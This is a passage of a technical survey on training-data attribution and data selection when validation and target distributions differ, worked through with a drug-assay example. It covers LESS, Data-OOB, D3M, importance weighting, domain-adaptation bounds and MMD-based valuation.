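The worst-case risk is the model's highest average loss on any distribution whose divergence from P is at most δ. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how fast this risk can change when the scores change, proportional to the steepest slope of the sampling rule. With a smooth rule, a small error in the scores can cause only a small change in the worst-case risk. The simple deletion rule jumps from 1 to 0 at a score of zero, so its slope there is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

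This guarantee limits how fast the risk changes but not how high it is, so it doesn't ensure good performance. Random sampling, for example, ignores the scores, so its slope is zero and it gets the strongest guarantee. The ball also excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to outcomes that have zero probability under P. If the old assays always label a certain molecule active and the new assay labels it inactive, no ball around the old data contains the new distribution, however large δ is.

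### Errors in the scores themselves

More validation labels reduce overfitting, but they do not correct an attribution method's errors in estimating how training data affects validation results. These errors can be large in LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, because its scores depend on which sample of the pool it uses for its preliminary warm-up run.

Changing only this sample can replace most of the examples that LESS selects. Across the six runs by Yang and colleagues, the median overlap between two runs' top 500 examples was 42%. The rankings of the whole pool also differed, with correlations between pairs of runs ranging from 0.10 to 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All six runs used the same target labels, so errors in those labels cannot explain the differences.

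One method warms up the model by training it briefly on the target examples instead of the pool, then selects the pool examples whose loss falls by the largest proportion during the warm-up. The same warm-up can be used for several pools, and mistakes in a pool can't distort it. In a test with photographs, this method did much better than LESS when 40% of the pool's labels were wrong, and about as well when the pool was clean.

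However, the new warm-up fits the target labels directly, and with few labels it could overfit them. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues train on only part of the target examples and measure how similar the gradient on that part is in direction to the gradient on the held-out part. They then subtract its similarity to the gradient on a general set of instructions, so that learning to follow instructions in general does not count as progress on the task. They use the result to decide how fast and how long to train.

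Yang and colleagues also limit how many parameters can change during the warm-up by using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights whose size depends on their rank. Rank-one adapters were enough to find useful data for TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering task, and raising the rank to 64 or 128 made the results worse. This is consistent with larger adapters overfitting the target examples, although they did not test that explanation separately.

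Averaged over four pools, the model trained on data selected by the new method scored 60.89 on TyDiQA, compared with 59.69 for LESS and 48.07 for random selection. The new method and LESS were within half a point of each other on MMLU (exam questions) and BBH (reasoning problems). On both, the original model without fine-tuning had a higher average score than either method.

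## When the labelled set comes from a different distribution

Suppose the chemists have no results from the new assay, so they use one of their older assays as the validation set. Fan and Barzilay's objection applies here, because such selection assumes that the validation and test sets have the same distribution. Lu and colleagues make the same point about Data Shapley and similar methods. Neither paper derives this requirement, and we can use the deletion formula to show that it is too strict. A validation set from another distribution can rank the training data exactly right or exactly in reverse.

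### Two gradients and two rankings

The formula for deleting training example i also works for a set of test examples if we replace the single test gradient by the average gradient over the set. Write g_V for the average over the validation set and g_Q for the average over the target. Then

change in validation loss ≈ g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / n

change in target loss ≈ g_Qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / n

The chemists can compute the first but want the second. Both use the same H, gᵢ and n, so they can differ only if g_V and g_Q differ.

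Computing the score more efficiently doesn't avoid this problem. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) swaps the roles of the training and validation sets and estimates each training example's influence from losses, without calculating the example's gradient. The swap works because the product of gradients is symmetric, so g_V still determines the ranking.

If g_V is a positive multiple of g_Q, the two lists of scores are proportional and the rankings are identical, whatever is in the pool. If it is a negative multiple, one ranking is the other upside down. Between these extremes, we can measure agreement by

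similarity = g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ g_Q / √(g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ g_V × g_Qᵀ H⁻¹ g_Q)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, measured with more weight on directions in which the training loss is nearly flat. Deletions move the parameters furthest in those directions.

In a correctly specified logistic regression, the gradients of the training examples have covariance matrix H, so the similarity is also the correlation, across a large pool, between validation scores and target scores. If it is positive, deleting the examples with harmful validation scores should lower the target loss on average, although some individual deletions will be mistakes. This assumes that the gradients are spread fairly symmetrically and that the deletions are small enough for the formula to hold.

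For an example with two parameters, suppose the old assay detected activity by fluorescence and the new one does not. Molecules that glow by themselves looked inactive in the old assay even when they blocked the enzyme. The first parameter is the weight on a chemical feature that matters equally in both assays, and the second is the weight on a molecule's own fluorescence. A model trained on a mixture of assays might have a first weight that is too high for both assays, and a second weight that is too high for the old assay and too low for the new one. That corresponds to g_V = (1, 1) and g_Q = (1, −1). With H equal to the identity matrix and n = 100, deleting one training example has these effects:

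| Gradient of the deleted example | Change in validation loss | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| (−2, 0) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| (−1, 3) | +0.02 | −0.04 |

The first example is the most harmful of the three by validation score, so the chemists would delete it first, which would make predictions for the new assay worse. They would keep the third, even though it harms those predictions the most. Only the second example, whose gradient involves just the shared feature, harms predictions for both the validation set and the new assay.

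The similarity between g_V and g_Q here is zero. If training gradients were equally common in every direction, half of the examples that the chemists score as harmful using the validation set would help the target, so they could do as well by choosing examples at random.

Real evaluation sets can differ and still give similar rankings. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated the influence of 200 training examples on 75 features, using several sets of prompts. Two sets of harmful requests with different class balances gave rankings that correlated at 0.86 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. Rankings from prompts that also included harmless requests correlated with the harmful-only rankings at 0.63 to 0.72. However, all of these sets contained harmful requests, so they had more in common than two assays might.

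### How each kind of shift changes the gradients

**Covariate shift.** Suppose the new assay would give the same results as the old one, but the candidates are a different kind of molecule. Suppose also that the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters (the true parameters) gives the right probability for every molecule.

If a molecule has a 70% chance of testing active, the model predicts 0.7 at the true parameters. The residual is −0.3 if the molecule tests active and +0.7 if it tests inactive, so its average is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The expected gradient is the average residual times the molecule's features, so it is also zero. The expected gradient is zero for every other molecule too, and therefore for any mixture of them. The same is true of Lu and colleagues' linear model, because its residual at the true parameters is only measurement noise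 with a mean of zero.

At the true parameters, g_V and g_Q both have an expected value of zero, and a zero gradient cannot be used to rank training examples. A fitted model's parameters differ slightly from the true ones, so its gradients aren't exactly zero. Part of the validation gradient comes from this estimation error and part from noise in the validation labels.

With n training examples and n_val validation examples from the same source, the variance of the noise part is about n/n_val times that of the estimation part. With 10,000 training molecules and 100 validation molecules, the ratio is about 100, so first-order scores would mostly reflect which of the 100 validation molecules happened to test active. The validation labels then add little, and it is more useful to ask which training inputs would reduce the estimation error for the candidates.

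Few models are correctly specified, and covariate shift can cause large errors when the model is wrong. Suppose a molecule's potency is exactly x(4 − x), where x is its lipophilicity, a measure of how readily it dissolves in fat. The chemists fit a straight line to four training molecules with x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose potencies are 0, 3, 4 and 3, and get 1 + x. Their validation molecules have x = 0, 1 and 2, and their candidates have x = 4.

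Deleting the training molecule at x = 3 lowers the mean squared error on the validation molecules from 1 to 0.22, but raises the squared error on the candidates from 25 to 69, because that molecule was the only evidence that potency stops rising. Every label is correct, and the relation between input and label never changes. The deleted molecule hurt only a straight line's fit in the range that the validation set covers. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled examples that are typical of the target, but these chemists have no validation molecule near x = 4 to upweight.

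**Label shift.** Here only the shares of active and inactive molecules change. Let a be the average gradient over active molecules. Where the training loss is lowest, the gradients of the actives and inactives in the pool cancel out. If a share π₀ of the pool is active, then the average gradient over any set with a share π of actives is

(π − π₀) / (1 − π₀) × a

The direction of this gradient depends only on whether the set has more or fewer actives than the pool. If the rise from 30% to 45% actives had been the only difference between AstraZeneca's two hERG assays, a validation set with 60% actives would have given the same ranking as the target. A set with 20% actives would have given the reverse ranking, although its share of actives is closer to the pool's. A random sample of the old data would have had 30% actives and an expected gradient of zero, so its ranking would have been only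 noise.

This is a counterexample to the claim that the two distributions must match. The result holds for expected gradients, so a small validation set would not reproduce it exactly. A laboratory that knew it had pure label shift could more simply give the active molecules more weight in training.

Under **concept shift**, the same molecule can have different labels in the two assays, so the validation labels can be misleading even if a validation molecule's structure is identical to a candidate's. Suppose a molecule has a 70% chance of testing active in the old assay and 20% in the new one. A model that has perfectly learned the old assay predicts 0.7. The molecule's expected gradient is zero under the old labels and 0.5 times its features under the new ones. Old labels contain no information about this difference, so collecting more of them would only make the chemists more certain that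 the gradient is zero.

Fan and Barzilay show three measurements of one molecule against CYP3A4, a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs. The three IC50 values are far apart, but the assay descriptions differ mainly in details such as the timing or the probe substrate, the compound whose breakdown the assay tracks. ChEMBL has more than 1,000 distinct assay descriptions for this enzyme alone. Fan and Barzilay also cite Landrum and Riniker's finding that over 25% of IC50 measurements for the same molecule and protein differ by more than a factor of ten.

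Chemists can rarely measure the shift between two assays directly, because fewer than 0.5% of ChEMBL assay pairs share any molecules. The large overlap between AstraZeneca's two hERG assays was unusual. Lu and colleagues assume that the relation between input and label is the same in the training and test data, and call the problem intractable without this assumption.

If the validation assay differs from the rest of the pool, it may share some conditions with the new assay. For example, an old assay with the new buffer but a different temperature could produce a gradient that is partly right. How much of it is right depends on whether buffer or temperature matters more for this enzyme. The chemists may know something about that, although the attribution scores do not show it.

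### Why plain errors are easier to find

Selection transfers best when the model's main error comes from the training pool. Suppose a random 20% of the pool's labels are flipped. The model will learn probabilities that are too close to one half, such as 74% where the correct probability is 90%. More confident predictions would then fit both an older assay with clean labels and the new assay better, so g_V and g_Q share a large component.

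Unlike ordinary estimation error, this error does not shrink as the pool grows, so a modest validation set is enough to detect it. This helps explain why Mai and colleagues needed so few clean images to find the wrong labels in their pool. Likewise, a potency value that is off by a factor of a thousand is bad training data for almost any assay on the same enzyme.

Treating every surprising label as an error risks discarding useful data. If one of twenty old assays used a protocol close to the new one, its results may look wrong next to the other nineteen but be the most useful data in the pool. Chemists who can trace a strange value to a mistake in the units have a reason to delete it that doesn't depend on the target. A bad attribution score alone is weaker evidence, because either an error or a difference in protocol could cause it.

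### Data-OOB, which needs no validation set

If plain errors are the main problem, the pool alone may be enough to find them. *Data-OOB* (Kwon and Zou, 2023) scores each training example by how well models not trained on it predict its label. OOB stands for "out of bag", a term from bagging, which trains many simple models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions.

Each resample draws as many examples as the pool contains, but with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. On average it misses about 37% of the data, as *A Machine Learning Alternative to P-values* (2017) explains, and these missing examples can serve as test data for that model. Kwon and Zou define the score of example i as

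score = (sum of Tᵢ over the models that did not train on i) / (number of such models)

For classification, Tᵢ is 1 if the model predicts the recorded label and 0 otherwise. For regression, it is the negative squared error.

Their experiments use 800 decision trees, so any given molecule is absent from the training samples of about 295 of them. If 280 of those trees predict the molecule's recorded label, its score is 0.95. If only 30 do, its score is 0.10 and the label is worth checking. The method is fast because the trees come from training an ordinary random forest. Scoring a million examples with 100 features each took less than 2.25 hours on one processor.

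The Data-OOB score does not measure the effect of deleting an example, but Kwon and Zou prove a link between the two. The average of all the scores estimates the accuracy of the individual trees on unseen data. If giving more weight to each of two examples would change this average by sufficiently different amounts, their Data-OOB scores are in the same order as those changes. However, this is accuracy on the pool, because Data-OOB uses the whole pool as the validation set instead of choosing a separate one.

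In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested eleven data valuation methods by flipping between 5% and 20% of the labels in training sets of 1,000 examples and checking which methods could find them. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the flipped labels and raises few false alarms. On a particle-physics dataset with 20% of labels flipped, Data-OOB scored 0.65, the next-best method 0.53 and random guessing 0.29. Across the datasets, influence functions did about as well as random guessing.

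Data-OOB was much worse at finding valuable examples. Jiang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring data first, expecting accuracy to fall quickly, but with Data-OOB it often fell more slowly than with random deletion. A likely reason is that an example scores highly when models trained on the other data already predict its label well, so it is probably labelled correctly but redundant.

Lu and colleagues found Data-OOB more useful for buying data. It came second in their comparison, after their own method, and beat random selection in all seven settings. On drug reviews, its mean squared error was 10.0, compared with 21.4 for random selection. The two findings are compatible because a buyer who can afford only a few examples does well with clean, typical ones, while someone who deletes typical examples from a large pool still has many like them.

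None of these experiments tests a shift. Lu and colleagues drew the buyers' and sellers' data from the same distribution, and Jiang and colleagues flipped labels at random. Suppose that 90% of a pool comes from a fluorescence assay and 10% from an assay like the new one. Where the two disagree about a molecule, most trees will have learned the fluorescence result, and the records from the second assay will get the low scores. Data-OOB suits a laboratory that wants to find records to check by hand, but deleting records automatically by the same scores would assume that the majority of the pool is right about the target.

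### Selecting for the worst of several groups

A laboratory with several labelled assays could choose training data that improve the worst result across all of them, instead of relying on one assay. It would be hoping that the new assay is no harder than the hardest of the old ones.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*. In one of their tasks, a model classifies faces in photographs as young or old. The training set has 40,000 photographs of young women and old men, but only 10,000 of old women and young men. A model can therefore do well on average by using gender to predict age, but this makes it less accurate on old women and young men.

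D3M needs a validation set in which each example has a group label as well as the correct answer. It has four steps.

1. Use TRAK to estimate how each training example affects the model's margin on each validation example.
2. Average these scores within each group, so that every training example has one score per group.
3. Combine the group scores into one, giving group g a weight proportional to exp(ℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the model's loss on that group.
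4. Delete every training example whose combined score is negative, and retrain.

If the four groups have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, the last group gets 54% of the weight. Jain and colleagues prefer this to looking at the worst group alone, because a model may do badly on more than one group.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for four tasks. In CelebA-Blond, 94% of the people labelled "blond" are women. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water backgrounds. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are a misleading clue.

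| Method | Group labels it needs | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Cutting all groups to equal size | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

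GroupDRO keeps all the data and trains the model to lower the worst group's loss. D3M matched GroupDRO approximately or did better, without group labels for the training data. It also deleted much less data than simple balancing does. On CelebA-Age, it discarded about 10,000 photographs, compared with 30,000 for equalising the groups. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 78.0% to 81.1%, so the gain for the worst group did not come from sacrificing the others.

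The deleted photographs with the worst scores included people with grey hair labelled "young" and people with bushy eyebrows labelled "old", and a large fraction of these labels were wrong. Deleting every photograph in the five worst such categories raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, more than half of D3M's improvement. This part of the benefit might carry over to a new set of photographs better than the rest, because an incorrect age label is wrong in any collection, but Jain and colleagues did not test that.

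### Finding the groups automatically

Often the data has no group labels. Jain and colleagues point out that the problem is then unsolvable in general, because any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on the group made up of its own mistakes. Auto-D3M therefore assumes that predictions on the groups of interest depend on different training data than predictions on the other examples.

For each class, the method takes every validation example's list of TRAK scores and finds the direction in which these lists vary most, the top principal component. It splits the validation examples into two groups along this direction, then runs D3M as before. Jain and colleagues set the dividing line so that the group with lower accuracy contains 35% of the class. For MultiNLI, they also looked through the components for one that separated sentences with and without negation, so a person still supplied some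 information about the groups.

On ImageNet, the largest differences within a class had recognisable causes, such as whether a person was holding the tench (a fish) or whether the cauliflower was cooked. For uncooked cauliflower, Auto-D3M raised accuracy from 63.6% to 79.4%, while accuracy over all of ImageNet fell by only 0.2 points. Each class has 50 test images, so class-level differences of a few points mean little.

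Auto-D3M infers only the group labels automatically. It still needs the correct answer for every validation example, so chemists could not run it on unlabelled candidates.

### When one group dominates the scores

Influence scores for different groups may also have different scales. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found this when they used LESS to choose fine-tuning data for seven tasks at once, with the same number of validation examples for each. Influence scores for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were much higher than those for most other tasks. LESS therefore chose many examples for their influence on MMLU, but the model trained on its selection scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 after random selection.

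Their method, BIDS, first rescales the influence scores so that they have the same mean and spread for each validation example. It then adds training examples one at a time, choosing the one whose influence on some validation example most exceeds the selected set's average influence on that example. This favours tasks that are underrepresented in the selection so far. With 10% of the pool, the average score over the seven tasks was 46.0 for BIDS, 44.4 for LESS and 44.9 for random selection.

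Most of BIDS's lead over random selection came from one task, a test of following precise instructions, where the score rose from 17.8 to 23.4. This is consistent with the idea that BIDS helps neglected groups. But BIDS could help this task only because the validation set contained examples of it.

### A target outside every group

Improving the worst group protects against shifts in group proportions, because the average loss on any mixture of the labelled groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. The chemists wouldn't need to know the proportions in advance. In all of Jain and colleagues' main experiments, the test data came from the same groups as the validation data, so these experiments support the method only for shifts in proportions.

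This protection is lost when the target is not such a mixture. In the model with two weights, suppose the laboratory has two old fluorescence assays, with average gradients of (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). Deleting the training example with gradient (−1, −3) would lower the loss by 0.04 on the first assay and by 0.025 on the second, so the example looks harmful under any weighting of the two. But deleting it would raise the loss on the new assay, which has a gradient of (1, −1), by 0.02. Adding more fluorescence assays would not have revealed the problem, because they would all share the property that the new assay lacks.

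Domain generalisation, which trains models on data from several sources for use on an unseen source, has a similar limit. Many of its methods require the model's internal representation of an input to be statistically independent of the source. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence requirement is right for every kind of shift.

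Suppose a laboratory sends only the molecules that looked active in a first screen to a follow-up assay. A molecule's assay is then associated with its activity, so a rule that removes all traces of the assay from the representation would also remove some of the information the model needs. The better rule requires the representation to be independent of the assay only among molecules with the same label. If the association came from a hidden common cause instead, the right rule would require independence across all molecules, regardless of label.

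Kaur and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with colours and rotations that changed between training and testing. When both changed, ordinary training reached 25.2% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model had learned to rely on a colour that no longer matched the label. Their method, which takes as input how each attribute relates to the label, reached 54.1% when both changed and 70.4% when only the colour changed. They add that the type of relation often cannot be inferred from the data, so someone who knows how the data arose has to specify it.

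Their theorem is about training rules, not about deleting data, but the chemists are in much the same position. Data selected against an older assay may also work for the new one, but this isn't guaranteed. It depends on facts about the two protocols that attribution scores don't capture. The chemists could test the approach by treating one old assay as the target, selecting data against another, and comparing the result with deleting the same amount of data at random. If selection repeatedly did better, that would be a reason to trust it for a new assay that differs from the old ones in the ways they differ from each other. It would be little evidence that selection works for a new detection method that none of the old assays used.

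## Reweighting labelled data to match unlabelled test inputs

The chemists know the structures of their candidate molecules, so they can work out which old molecules resemble the candidates. They can't tell from the structures whether the new assay would give the old molecules the same labels.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, have each labelled the same 1,000 molecules as active or inactive, and they disagree about every one. Real assays disagree less than this, but the extreme case keeps the arithmetic simple. Chemists with 300 candidate molecules must decide which laboratory's data to train on.

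They should use whichever dataset agrees with the new assay, Alder's or Birch's. But beforehand they can observe only the 1,000 structures, both sets of labels and the 300 candidate structures, which are the same in both cases. Any selection method will therefore make the same choice in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Mixing the two datasets doesn't help, because each prediction about a candidate is right in exactly one of the two cases. A model's accuracies in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so no method can guarantee accuracy above 50%.

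Covariate shift, the assumption that an input's label does not depend on which distribution it came from, would rule this out if the chemists knew which laboratory it applied to. But the assumption is weaker than it looks even with one source of labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied learning from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift, even when it is combined with either one of two further assumptions: that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, or that some classifier in a known, simple class does well on both.

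In one example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source has the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target has the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point is in both sets, so no point has two different labels and covariate shift holds. The two sets also cover the line in nearly the same way. Yet a simple classifier that fits the source perfectly is wrong on almost every target point.

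Molecules rarely alternate like this, because similar structures tend to have similar activity, so the chemists are relying on that similarity as well as on covariate shift. Almost any two assays in ChEMBL satisfy covariate shift trivially, because few pairs of assays share a molecule on which their labels could differ.

### The term that needs target labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper bound on a classifier's target error. Leaving out a term for the limited number of unlabelled inputs, it is

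target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence depends only on the inputs. For each pair of classifiers in the class, we compare how often the two disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

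The bound comes from comparing our model with that best joint classifier, h*. Our model's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. This disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

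Now suppose the new assay agrees with Alder, the candidates follow the same distribution as the 1,000 old molecules, and the model class can fit either laboratory's labels perfectly. The source error and the divergence are then zero for both datasets. But λ is 0 for Alder's data and 1 for Birch's, because any prediction that matches Birch's label contradicts the new assay's. The chemists can estimate the source error and the divergence but not λ, which is the only term that differs between the datasets.

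A small λ and a small divergence are together sufficient, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes both as necessary. Under strong assumptions, unlabelled inputs can still reduce the number of labels needed. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and no more labelled examples are needed than in ordinary learning.

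### Weighting the validation gradients

From here on, assume that covariate shift holds between the validation set and the target, and that every kind of candidate also occurs in the validation distribution. The chemists can then correct an attribution score, which goes wrong when the average validation gradient differs from the average target gradient. A molecule has the same expected gradient in both distributions, and only its frequency differs. They therefore multiply each validation gradient by an importance weight,

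w(x) = probability of x in the target / probability of x in the validation data

and average the results. With enough data, this weighted average equals the target gradient.

Suppose the validation set is 80% group A and 20% group B, while the candidates are 20% A and 80% B. The model has one parameter, and the average gradient is +1 in group A and −1 in group B. The unweighted validation gradient is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, but the target gradient is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B, so the weighted validation gradient is

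0.8 × 0.25 × (+1) + 0.2 × 4 × (−1) = −0.6

Weighting leaves the rest of the deletion formula unchanged. With H = 1 and n = 100, deleting a training example whose gradient is +1 appears to raise the loss by 0.006 before weighting and to lower it by 0.006 afterwards, so the chemists would now delete an example they would otherwise have kept.

Statisticians use the same weights to choose between models. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each validation loss by its weight. The resulting estimate of the target error is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its bias disappears as the sample grows (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026).

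### How many labels remain after weighting

Weighting makes the average less precise, because a few labels now count for most of it. If the noise in each gradient has the same variance, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

labels. This number is the effective sample size. With 100 validation molecules in the example, the weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100, and their squares to 80 × 0.0625 + 20 × 16 = 325. The effective sample size is 10,000/325, or about 31. If group B made up 1% of the validation set and 99% of the candidates, with the shares of A reversed, it would be about 1. Overfitting to the validation labels therefore becomes more of a risk after weighting.

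A compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of a power of one half.

| Weights | Group A | Group B | Average gradient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +0.6 | 100 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| Full | 0.25 | 4 | −0.6 | 31 |

Taking the square root of the weights doubles the effective sample size, but here it also removes all the signal, so the ranking would be only noise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that people usually pick a single exponent, often by importance-weighted cross-validation, so the final predictions ignore the uncertainty about how much correction to apply.

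Old assays have another bias if chemists tested only the molecules they thought promising. Ulichney and Coston correct for both biases when they estimate a model's loss on a new population. They divide the importance weight by the probability that an example of that kind received a label. If a laboratory tested one in ten of the molecules that looked inactive in a first screen, each of those results gets ten times the weight. This works only if the decision to test depended on recorded features. Their full method also predicts the loss from the features. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true loss more closely than methods that correct only one bias.

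Reweighting can do harm if covariate shift does not hold. Suppose that group B's average gradient is −1 in the old assay but +1 in the new one. The target gradient is then +1, and weighting changes the score's sign from right to wrong. The chemists cannot tell this case from the original example, because the old labels and all the structures are the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe the same problem with reweighting training data. Among tasks that look identical to the learner, reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on another.

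Weighting a neural network's training loss may also have little effect. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), it did not stop a network from favouring the more common class. The paper's test of covariate shift was inconclusive because every method's validation accuracy was about 50% on a two-class task. A network that can fit every training example may not have to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on another, whatever their weights. Attribution avoids this problem because it applies the weights to validation gradients after training.

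### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows the true probabilities of molecules, so the chemists have to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell validation inputs from target inputs. If s(x) is its predicted probability that x came from the target, then

w(x) ≈ s(x) / (1 − s(x)) × (number of validation inputs) / (number of target inputs)

Of the 100 validation molecules and 300 candidates, group A contains 80 validation molecules and 60 candidates. A good classifier gives members of group A s = 60/140, so their odds are 60/80 = 0.75 and their weight is 0.75 × 100/300 = 0.25. Group B contains the other 20 validation molecules and 240 candidates, so its members have odds of 12 and a weight of 4. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues use the same kind of classifier to measure the divergence between two distributions, which is larger when the classifier separates them better.

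Kernel mean matching finds the weights without estimating probabilities. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, for example 1 for identical molecules and close to 0 for very different ones. For any molecule, we can compute its average similarity to the candidates and its weighted average similarity to the validation set. Kernel mean matching chooses the weights that make these two averages as close as possible across all molecules, usually with an upper limit on each weight. If the kernel is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the weights are again 0.25 and 4.

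Neither method can help with candidates unlike anything in the validation set. If 30% of the candidates belong to a chemical family that the old assay never tested, the validation set has no gradients from that family to upweight. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives this part of the target its own term in an error bound, separate from the part that reweighting can correct. The average weight over the validation set should be close to 1, and a lower value is a warning sign. Here it would be about 0.7, because the validation molecules represent only 70% of the candidates.

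High-dimensional inputs cause a similar problem even when the distributions overlap. Chemists often describe a molecule by a couple of thousand yes-or-no features. With that many features, a flexible classifier can separate 100 old molecules from 300 candidates by chance, and it will then give nearly every old molecule a weight close to zero. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) avoids such probability ratios because their estimates are unstable in high dimensions.

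Using fewer features makes the weights more stable but the covariate shift assumption less plausible. Suppose the chemists describe molecules only by size and lipophilicity. Molecules with the same description may differ in activity, and the old and new collections may contain them in different proportions. Among molecules with the same description, the label would then depend on the collection, even if both assays gave identical results for every molecule.

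The procedure in *proxymate* (2026) checks for these failures by testing whether weighting narrows the gap between the validation set and the target. If the gap is too large, it marks the validation as unreliable and recommends labelling some target examples or restricting the model to a narrower population.

### Correcting for a change in class shares

Under label shift, actives look the same in both datasets and only their share changes. The weights therefore depend only on the label, but to compute them the chemists need to know what share of the candidates is active.

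The model's predictions can be used to estimate the share of candidates that are active. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of actives and misclassifies 10% of inactives as active. If a share π of the candidates is active, the model will classify 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) of them as active. If that fraction is 41.5%, then π = (0.415 − 0.1)/0.7 = 45%. If 30% of the validation set is active, each active in it gets a weight of 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 and each inactive a weight of 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79.

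This works even when many individual predictions are wrong, as long as the error rates are the same for the candidates. It becomes unstable when the model calls actives and inactives "active" at nearly the same rate, because the calculation divides by the difference between the two rates. The chemists also have to know that they face label shift. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that few researchers test assumptions of this kind, even in controlled experiments where they could.

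### Choosing training data that resemble the test inputs

The chemists could also choose the training molecules most similar to the candidates, without using gradients. This requires a measure of distance between two sets of inputs.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance that kernel mean matching makes small. Zhu and colleagues derive a simple score for how each training example affects it:

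score = average similarity to the reference inputs − average similarity to the other training inputs

The formula, which doesn't require a trained model, gives higher scores to molecules that resemble the candidates and are unlike the rest of the pool. A molecule with an average similarity of 0.30 to the candidates and 0.45 to the rest of the pool scores −0.15, so the chemists would delete it before one that scores zero.

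MMD on the inputs also ignores labels, so Zhu and colleagues point out that it cannot detect wrong labels or concept shift. They add a second score that compares each training label with the predictions of a classifier trained on a clean validation set. Training this classifier again requires labels from a distribution like the target.

If each training molecule is a small pile of earth and each candidate is a hole, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move the earth into the holes, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. The calculation also gives each training example a value that indicates how the Wasserstein distance would change if that example had more weight. The examples to drop are those that would increase it.

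Wasserstein dual values can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues show that the exact values are not unique and that the usual faster approximation adds its own error. They compared each method's top 100 examples with the top 100 found by removing each example and recomputing the distance. The overlap was 60% for LAVA, a well-known method based on approximate dual values, and 99% for the MMD score. However, a method that ranks examples correctly by distance may still rank them incorrectly by test loss.

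*Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang et al., 2024) compares how much data it takes to estimate MMD and the Wasserstein distance. MMD's estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Halving the Wasserstein distance's estimation error in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many.

Xu and colleagues use MMD to judge a seller's whole supply from a small preview. If a share ε of a seller's data comes from an unwanted distribution and the rest matches the target, the seller's MMD from the target is ε times that of the unwanted data. Suppose one seller has 10% unwanted data with an MMD of 0.5 from the target, and another has 40% with an MMD of 0.1. The sellers' overall MMDs are 0.05 and 0.04, so the second seller's data is slightly closer to the target despite containing four times the share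 of unwanted data. When no target sample is available, they use an equal mixture of all the sellers' data as the reference, which favours data resembling what most sellers offer.

### A buyer with only unlabelled X-rays

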